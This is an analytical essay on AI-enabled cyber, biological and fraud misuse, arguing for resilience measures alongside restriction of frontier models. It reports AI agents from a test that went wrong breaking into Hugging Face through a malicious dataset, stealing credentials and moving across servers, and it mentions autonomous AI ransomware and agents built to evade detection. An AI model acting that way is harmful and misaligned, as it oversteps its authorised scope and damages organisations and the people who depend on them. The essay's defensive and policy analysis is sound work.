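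Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people use. A small dental practice doesn't need Mythos Preview if Microsoft uses it to repair Windows and the update installs automatically. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software used in many kinds of products, was also among the first partners. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

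This defence is weaker for specialised software. If a clinic's records program comes from a small company without early access, repairs to Windows won't fix the program's own flaws. Large firms also gain commercially because they can tell customers they have searched their products with a better model. According to jyn.dev, both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, have done a lot of good, but it is slightly dubious that the companies turned them into products after the initial funding. The companies do give free credits to security organisations.

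How much the excluded defenders lost depends on how much better the restricted model was. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He also criticises Anthropic for withholding details while almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint about secrecy by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding before it releases the details, so that outsiders can later check that they match what it originally recorded.

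Tests by Xiao and colleagues partly support Schneier. They gave several Claude models 18 Firefox fixes and asked the models to trigger the flaws those fixes repaired. Mythos Preview triggered 14, and Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, triggered 11. But Mythos Preview turned eight of the flaws into working exploits, while Opus 4.8 did so for only two. The comparison is imperfect because triggering a flaw from its fix is easier than discovering one. All the figures also come from Anthropic, which sells both models.

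If the pattern holds more widely, restricting the strongest model hinders attackers more than excluded defenders, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders mostly need to find a flaw and show that it is real, which publicly available models were already good at. The safeguards on those models can still get in defenders' way, which is why Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Anthropic now lifts some safeguards for security professionals whose identity it has verified.

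The objection is therefore right about who got the model first, but differences in D matter more than differences in access. Access to Mythos Preview in April would not have given a school the staff to install an update in August. Anthropic has begun to support this kind of routine work for open-source projects by partnering with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation initiative that will help maintainers sort through the reports they receive.

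## How much misuse a society can withstand

Many organisations will not finish their defences before attackers have capable open-weight models, so some attacks will succeed. The case for resilience holds only if societies can withstand the damage. They probably can for most cyberattacks, despite the losses, because victims can rebuild their computers and restore their data. Defences against a contagious biological weapon are much slower and have large gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

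### Three ways to reduce harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe AI misuse as a chain of five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Refusal training and withholding weights act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three, after the capability has spread.

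The main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a deceptive message written for that person, often to get a password. Suppose the target works for an arms manufacturer, and the criminal has an open-weight model that can write thousands of such messages.

- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details private, which gives the model less to work with. A realistic threat of prison may put some criminals off.
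- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and limit sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- Remedy reduces the damage after an attack succeeds. If the manufacturer keeps false designs among the real ones, a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot trust them. The manufacturer's own government can also discourage its engineers from working for the buyer, because files rarely contain everything needed to build a weapon.

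Some of these measures work less well against AI. A model can search years of old conference programmes for employees' names, and staff who have learned to look for clumsy English will miss a well-written message. Limiting access to files still works, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a fake message.

For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest agreements between countries to prosecute the attackers, AI tools that find and repair flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Backup power and drills are useful whether a storm, a human hacker or an AI agent causes the failure, so they are worth having even if open-weight models turn out to be less dangerous than feared.

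### What tips the balance

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to do harm with how hard it is to stop or absorb that harm. AI can shift the balance towards attackers simply by making attempts cheaper. A criminal who wants money will attack a target only if:

chance of success × gain from success > cost of an attempt

If an attack costs $1,000 per attempt and has a 1% chance of success, it is only worth making on targets that would yield more than $100,000. If the cost falls to $20, that threshold drops to $2,000, and criminals can profitably attack schools and dental practices they used to ignore. A fall of this size is realistic, judging by AISI's July comparison of what models cost to run on short hacking tasks.

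The total harm depends on three quantities:

annual damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces their chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage. The table gives an invented example in which cheaper AI leads to ten times as many attempts and a society then adds the three kinds of protection one after another.

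| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI makes attacks cheaper | 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $10 million |
| After, with no new protection | 100,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Avoidance stops a fifth of attempts | 80,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $80 million |
| Defence halves the chance of success | 80,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $40 million |
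| Remedy cuts the damage by three-quarters | 80,000 | 1% | $12,500 | $10 million |

Because the three quantities multiply, no single measure has to be nearly perfect. The society in the example returns to its original losses even though 800 attacks a year still succeed, up from 200. However, the table does not include the cost of the protection.

The speed of repair matters because attackers can use the same flaw against everyone who has not yet fixed it. Bernardi and colleagues hope that defenders with frontier models can find and fix flaws faster than attackers with older models can exploit them. The Firefox case showed that finding flaws quickly is not enough if users receive the fixes late.

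Having many targets usually helps attackers, because they can choose the weakest. But when millions of people use the same software, one fix can protect them all. Tse and colleagues warn, though, that flaws in a popular open-weight model can spread to everything built on it and cause many systems to fail together. If thousands of companies used the same model to monitor their networks, an attacker who learned what it fails to detect could evade detection at all of them.

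Expected harm is a misleading measure of risk when the worst case is extreme. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people has the same expected toll as 10,000 deaths every year. A health system can hire staff and build wards to handle 10,000 deaths a year, but it could not cope with ten million at once.

| Harm | Cost of an attempt | Time needed to repair | Who is exposed | Worst case |
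|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at an organisation | Low and falling | Days to months, longer for old equipment | Anyone with a computer network | Long failures of power or hospital care |
| Release of a contagious pathogen | High, since it takes materials and laboratory skill | Months for a new vaccine | Potentially everyone, from one release | A pandemic |
| Fraud with faked voices or messages | Very low | Minutes to weeks, if a bank can recover the money | Nearly everyone | Ruined households and heavy losses |
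| Election manipulation | Low | Days for a correction, months for a new vote | All voters | A government that many people consider illegitimate |

### What protects against hacking

Basic security still stops many attacks by AI agents. In the autumn campaigns that British and American agencies described, the attackers mostly used known weaknesses, common passwords and configuration mistakes. A second login step defeats a guessed password, however many an agent can try. Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI-driven attacks such precautions prevent, so the evidence for this is how the attackers got in.

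The Cloud Security Alliance argues in a review of the July break-in at Hugging Face that basic precautions alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Test results support this. By December, OpenAI's newest closed models could break into Zero Energy, AISI's well-secured but undefended test network. If open-weight models catch up after the usual delay, good basic security will stop a smaller share of attacks than it does now.

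Organisations then have to detect the intruders they failed to keep out. The Cloud Security Alliance lists signs that an attacker is an AI agent, including many simultaneous actions, repeated actions, made-up details in the logs and routes through the network that a human would be unlikely to take. Defenders can use these signs today, but the signs are based on how current agents behave, and attackers have good reason to build agents that are harder to detect.

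Police can reduce the number of attempts by disrupting the services criminals depend on. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024. In June 2026 it took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that spread malicious software disguised as updates, and Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites distributing the software. Such gains are often temporary. Among other criminal services that police disrupted, Bumblebee returned after five months, DanaBot within six and SystemBC within three.

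Each disruption still slows criminals down. They have to find new suppliers and rebuild their tools, and they trust each other less afterwards. Uren compares disrupting them to mowing a lawn. Open-weight models make disruption less effective in one respect, because police who seize one criminal's server do not take away anyone else's copy of the model.

Recovery matters most when all other defenses have failed. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent without any human direction. A later version targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and which companies may not have backed up. Forlini (2026) reports this in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

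An offline backup protects other organisations as well as its owner, because ransomware becomes less profitable as fewer victims pay. But a backup cannot make stolen medical records private again or undo delays in patients' care while a hospital's systems were down.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the company responded to the July break-in. The company published it before anyone had traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents.

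The agents entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. The agents then gained control of the machine, collected credentials for other systems and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. They worked from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, which makes an attack harder to follow than one from a single machine.

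AI helped Hugging Face detect the break-in. The company uses language models to separate real security threats from the thousands of harmless alerts a large website produces each day, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. News reports credited GLM-5.2 with the detection as well, but Hugging Face mentions the model only when describing the investigation that followed.

Investigators had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, so closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests. GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers, helped reconstruct the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

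Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. The intruders had reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered any public models.

The computing for such an investigation is affordable. GLM-5.2, stored at 4 bits per parameter, fits on four data-centre chips, which rent for $288 a day at $3 an hour each. A small company could find the money more easily than people who can set up the model and interpret its findings during an emergency. Hugging Face therefore advises others to choose and test a model before they need it.

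### Do open tools help defenders more?

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face concludes from the episode that defenders need tools as capable as those of attackers, who already use agents that ignore safeguards. He told Forlini that open source is the fastest way to give everyone these tools, "not just the biggest companies". Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, goes further in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), arguing that AI security comes from openness instead of barriers. Both lead companies that benefit when more people use open-weight models, though this doesn't make them wrong.

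Henry Papadatos replies in The Next Web that a ransomware gang adapts much faster than a hospital. If both receive the same new model on the same day, the gang will be using it while the hospital is still deciding whether to allow it.

The Hugging Face case supports Delangue on one point. Safeguards designed to stop attackers blocked a victim that needed to act quickly, and a downloadable model solved the problem. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* emphasizes that a closed model caused the attack and other closed models then failed to help. But Hugging Face is one of the best-prepared defenders in the world for this kind of emergency. It already had AI monitoring its alerts, servers that could run a very large model, and staff who knew how to use it, all of which a typical hospital lacks.

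The agents were also part of a test that had gone wrong. No criminal was trying to sell the data or extort the company, so the episode gives little idea of how well Hugging Face would have coped with someone who was.

Closed developers can give defenders much of the same help. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations more freedom to use its models for cyber defence. If Hugging Face had been a member before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would still have had to send the attacker's data to OpenAI, whose agents were the attacker. An organisation with its own copy of a capable model can respond to an emergency without having to trust another company.

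The episode also prompted arguments against safeguards in general. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face rejected that reading, writing that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Papadatos's objection is harder to answer because it also applies to closed tools. Slow organisations benefit from AI defences mainly when somebody else runs them. A hospital that buys security monitoring from a specialist company gets better protection when that company adopts a new model, without its own staff having to change anything. Delangue is probably right that open models help skilled defenders, including such specialists. Whether they help defenders overall depends on how many organisations have a skilled defender protecting them.

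### Defences against biological attack

In biology, repair is slower and the worst possible outcome is far worse. An attacker who wants to make a known virus without a sample needs its genetic material, so screening DNA orders is a form of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for more rigorous screening because AI is making expert knowledge easier to get.

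Screening of DNA orders is widespread but incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of companies that screen their orders, has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Attackers who know which companies do not screen can order from them, so screening does not necessarily stop 80% of attackers. Companies that screen also miss dangerous orders. In a test that MIT researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Suppliers may have improved since then, but machines that let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories create another gap unless manufacturers build screening into the machines.

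DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used, unlike filtering a model's training text. Screening could therefore protect against models that are already public, which no change in release policy can do.

If an attack succeeds, the response starts with surveillance. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and some cities test sewage for traces of disease. Most routine tests are designed to detect particular known pathogens, so they can miss a new or heavily altered one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal unexpected pathogens, but it costs more and far fewer places do it.

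Vaccines take much longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine against it on 2 December, almost eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has set a target of 100 days for future pandemics. Even if scientists meet it, factories have to produce billions of doses and health workers have to deliver them. Existing drugs can help sooner, but only if they happen to work against the new disease.

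The growth of an outbreak shows why early measures matter so much. If the number of infections doubles every d days, then:

infections after t days = infections at the start × 2^(t/d)

Suppose 50 people are infected when doctors notice the outbreak, and a vaccine arrives 100 days later. If infections double every 10 days, about 51,000 people will have been infected by then. Masks, better ventilation and isolation of the sick might lengthen the doubling time to 25 days, which would hold the total to 800. With a doubling time of 50 days, it would be 200. Noticing the outbreak 20 days earlier, when infections were doubling every 10 days, would also have cut the starting number to about a quarter.

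Protective equipment is valuable even before anyone knows which pathogen they are facing. A well-fitting respirator filters out most airborne particles, whether they carry an old virus or a new one, and governments can store respirators for years. Few governments have enough for everyone who would have to keep working during a pandemic. Even hospitals in rich countries ran short in early 2020.

A society can absorb an attack with a toxin more easily than one with a contagious pathogen. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, so hospitals that have the right treatment can limit the deaths, whereas a pathogen can keep spreading from person to person. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a harmful process may do permanent damage before a society can adapt. Their example is mass unemployment, but a pandemic fits the description better.

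### Fraud and manipulation

People and institutions can adapt to fraud quickly when they have a second way to check a claim. If a caller sounds exactly like a company's director and asks for money, an employee can call the director back on a known number. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, hold unusual payments and return stolen money. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies handle AI risks, distinguishes coping, which preserves an existing system, from adaptation, which may require changing it. Giving up voice as proof of identity is adaptation, and it protects people even when nobody can detect the fake.

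Labels on AI-generated material help less. A company that hosts a model can mark the images the model produces, but Tse and colleagues note that users of open-weight models can remove such marks. Attaching proof of origin to genuine photographs and recordings is more promising, because a forger can't make a fake look authentic by removing a mark. Proof of origin also makes it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated.

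Courts can order a new election in extreme cases, as they have in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia for various reasons. A new vote is expensive and can damage trust if judges order it too readily. Remedies for faked sexual images are weak. Websites can remove copies and police can prosecute the person who made them, but the victim cannot make viewers forget what they saw.

### Is restriction still worth the effort?

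Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that in a future where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, governments will need to spend less effort on export bans and mandatory safeguards and more on improving security in government and business. Since June, when Uren made this argument, open-weight models have caught up with Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks, though they still need far more than a desktop computer to run.

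Uren's account of police work suggests a reply. Disrupting criminal services is worthwhile even though they return within months, because each interruption sets the criminals back. Delaying a dangerous model by six months could be worthwhile for the same reason, even if nobody can prevent its release permanently. The opposing argument is also specific to hacking, where better security is a realistic alternative. Telling a government to rely on better vaccines instead would be less convincing while vaccines take most of a year.

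Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In their view, AI's effects are limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. They are setting up a research organisation to study these limits and ways to strengthen institutions.

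If change is as slow as that view suggests, organisations that take years to make good use of AI may also take years to defend themselves against it. Criminal groups face some of the same difficulties, such as finding skilled members and laundering money, but they can try a new model without going through a procurement process. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on reforming institutions therefore makes sense, since money for security will achieve little in an organisation that can't spend it quickly.

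Some writers see no adequate defence against the worst uses of open models. They point out that most safeguards AI companies propose require the company to keep control of the weights. Some forecasters answer that the owners of much stronger closed models could neutralise any threat from open ones. The pessimists reply that this would require surveillance of private computers around the world, which no country could set up quickly or alone. They add that it would also concentrate power in a few governments and companies, endangering freedoms that open models help to protect.

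This pessimism is most persuasive for contagious weapons. Applied to misuse in general, it leaves out protections that don't involve the model, such as offline backups and checks on DNA orders, which a society can introduce without monitoring what people run at home.

Petropoulos and colleagues want safeguards, resilience and release standards to strengthen one another. They suggest that experts in each dangerous field lead the preparations and exchange information with government AI institutes. Biologists could tell testers which abilities would matter most in an attack, and testers could warn biologists when a model is close to having them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has a scientific board that assesses new technologies in a similar way.

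Özcan and colleagues likewise want stricter rules for the most capable models alongside investment in public institutions. Bernardi and colleagues add a reason for supporters of open models to welcome such spending. The better a society can withstand misuse, the more knowledge it can safely leave open. Blocking a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, may hinder terrorists, but it also hinders students and scientists who study disease.

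Combining restriction with resilience has the strongest case, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. A six-month delay achieves little unless hospitals use it to improve their defences, and those that do can use every extra month. But the two approaches compete for political attention. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. This could help with runaway agents on a company's own servers, but it would not stop a model running on a criminal's servers.

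### Who pays and who is left exposed

Developers who release weights pay very little of the cost of adapting to them. A hospital must buy better security because of models it had no part in creating, and its patients or taxpayers ultimately pay for it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* contrasts what companies spend on making AI more capable with the "tiny fraction" that goes to the institutions that must absorb it. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation makes up 27% of all spending on climate change.

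Bernardi and colleagues call on governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation. Governments could also charge AI developers for it, but they would struggle to collect anything from a foreign company that gives its model away. If they charged only the developers they can tax, the others would gain an advantage. Public money is the most obvious source for protections that benefit everyone, such as disease surveillance, because no single hospital or company would gain enough to pay for them alone.

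Private spending leaves gaps even where the buyer gets more of the benefit. A school that postpones a security update risks its own files, but an attacker may also use its computers to reach parents, suppliers and other schools. The school has no reason to count their losses when it sets its budget, so it will tend to spend too little on security. One public grant to repair software that thousands of schools use can achieve more than the same money divided among the schools, provided they then receive the update automatically.

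People with the fewest alternatives are likely to suffer most. A bank can refund a customer who loses $5,000 to a faked voice, but someone who sent the same sum in cash or cryptocurrency may never get it back. A large hospital can send patients elsewhere while it restores its systems after a cyberattack, but a region's only hospital may have nowhere nearby to send them. Poorer countries have fewer security specialists and smaller stocks of protective equipment, and in 2021 they waited months longer than rich ones for COVID-19 vaccines.
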